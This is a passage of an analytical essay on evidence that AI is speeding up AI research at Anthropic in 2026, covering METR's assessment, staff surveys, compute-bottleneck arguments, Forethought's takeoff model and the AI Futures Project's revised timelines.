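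### METR's assessment

By November there were more data points, and METR, an outside organisation, had seen them. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

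METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Anthropic's index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought AI probably accounted for most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80 per cent.

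If hardware and software contributed equally to progress before the speed-up, and hardware kept its old pace, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.9 times the old rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, overall progress without it would have run at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9/1.18). The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.1 at the two ends of the confidence interval.

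The second result matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as the April card describes it, treats a doubling of the pace of progress *due to AI* as a dangerous threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. By METR's central estimates, AI alone contributed somewhat less than a doubling, but the uncertainty is easily large enough for Cotra to be right.

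Anthropic had the right to redact the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

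The index could exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on such tasks. METR also thinks Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

### What changed between April and November

Much of the difference comes from newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7x, and adding the newest models raised it to 1.9x. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. That reading no longer fits the data once the internal models are included.

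The two judgements about the cause conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was explaining gains that came before Mythos Preview, when its researchers had weaker AI assistants. METR was describing October 2026, and it agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Human research could have started the acceleration, with AI later sustaining it.

Neither analysis has a control group, such as a similar laboratory whose researchers worked without AI, and neither separates AI-written optimisations from other kinds of AI help. METR saw internal data on utilisation and on the efficiency of running models, but its published findings don't include how much faster either improved. If METR counted operations, its finding about training compute means that faster training kernels can't have been the main direct cause, because they would have shown up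 as faster growth in training compute. They could still have helped by reducing the computing time that experiments needed.

### Surveys and code counts

Estimates of researchers' productivity gains are much larger. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain can differ from the company's. METR (2026) had made similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and question framing. In METR's own survey of technical workers, reported in May, the median respondent estimated a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the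 value of their work.

Measuring how much work AI does avoids some of these problems. By August 2026, Claude could complete most of the task from a brief instruction in 26 per cent of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But this share could rise a long way without speeding up the company if the remaining tasks take most of the time. Kwa estimates from the amount of merged code that each researcher's output rose 2x to 2.8x. His estimate has the same limitation, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

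### Whether scarce compute limits the gain

To get from researchers' productivity to the pace of progress, one has to know how much progress depends on labour and how much on compute for experiments. A common model multiplies the two:

pace of progress ∝ labour^α × experimental compute^(1 − α)

In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, which implies a weight α of about 0.19. With that weight, the 4x gain its staff reported would speed up progress by 1.3x. With the weight of 0.55 that Kwa cites, the same gain would speed it up by 2.1x.

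We can't tell from the November figures which weight is right. An AI contribution of 1.6x fits a 12-fold gain in productivity if α is 0.19, but a gain of only 2.4x if α is 0.55. Either the staff's estimates are roughly correct and extra labour helps little, or labour matters a great deal and the staff greatly overestimate what AI does for them. The second seems more likely, given how badly developers have judged their own speed before. Redwood Research proposes a demanding test for such self-reports, in which a true 4x acceleration would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI but staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

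Those who expect compute to limit progress argue that researchers can't tell whether an idea works until they try it at large scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models and fail in large ones. If a laboratory can run only ten large experiments a month, a thousand extra researchers will mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. The strictest version of this argument assumes that experiments can't be sped up. If waiting for them takes 40 per cent of the time, no amount of labour can make progress more than 2.5 times as fast. Scale-dependent innovations make the problem worse, because part of past software progress depended on larger training runs.

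The opposing argument is that researchers would adapt to limited compute. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down by only 40 per cent. With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could choose its experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. Davidson and Houlden also point out that software has improved even though the largest models grew as fast as the hardware did, which meant that laboratories could never run many experiments at that scale. Improving data may also take fewer large experiments than developing a new design.

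Software optimisation increases effective compute. Faster programs allow more experiments on the same chips, as does better judgement about which experiments to run. If the 2.3x saving that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Claude Opus 5.5 held throughout a laboratory, progress would be 1.5x faster (the square root of 2.3) under a model that weights compute and labour equally, even with no gain in labour.

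METR saw no sign that experimental compute, training compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It said its view had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The acceleration happened without faster growth in training compute, which is some evidence against a tight limit but doesn't rule out one that begins at 3x or 5x. Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards strong bottlenecks but calls the evidence for them shaky.

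### Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, ask what would happen if AI took over all the research. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its hardware stays the same. Better software then provides more AI labour, which improves the software again.

The result depends mainly on three quantities, one of which is the initial speed-up. With an α of 0.5 and an allowance for researchers duplicating each other's work, the formula gives 2.8x from the greater number of researchers and 5.5x from their greater speed, or 15x together. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, with a range from 2x to 32x, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easy improvements.

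The next is the return to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In their model,

growth rate of software ∝ S^(λα − β), with r = λα/β

where S is the level of software, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. If r is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If r is below 1, the initial speed-up fades. At their median of 1.2, each doubling of S takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

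The median estimate of r is fragile because several steps in its derivation are guesses, and slightly different guesses would put r below 1. The estimate starts at 1.4, a measurement for image-recognition software. It rises to 4 with allowances for more capable models and later training, then falls to 1.2 with allowances for fixed hardware and for ideas getting harder to find. The estimated range is 0.4 to 3.6.

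The last quantity is how much software can still improve before it reaches its limits, which they estimate at 6 to 16 factors of ten. As software approaches those limits, r falls to zero and progress stops.

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it made at least ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

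Automation would speed up progress even without this runaway loop. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that hardware keeps growing and that returns are too low for progress to accelerate by itself. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and total progress about 2.1 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to that, although people still direct the research there. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Davidson's inputs were too cautious, that METR's figure is too high, or that some of the acceleration has other causes and will not last.

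### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project uses effective compute to predict when AI will automate coding completely. Its model uses METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute this would require, then calculates when a leading company will reach that amount. If the target is 1,000 times today's effective compute, a company whose effective compute grows 10x a year would reach it in three years. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, it would take about 19 months.

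The assumed speed-up has moved the forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's next update, in the summer, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

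The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, made a much larger change. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast saw only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the forecast. Reaching the 1,000-fold target would take 28 months if the true acceleration were 1.3x, but only a year if it were 3x.
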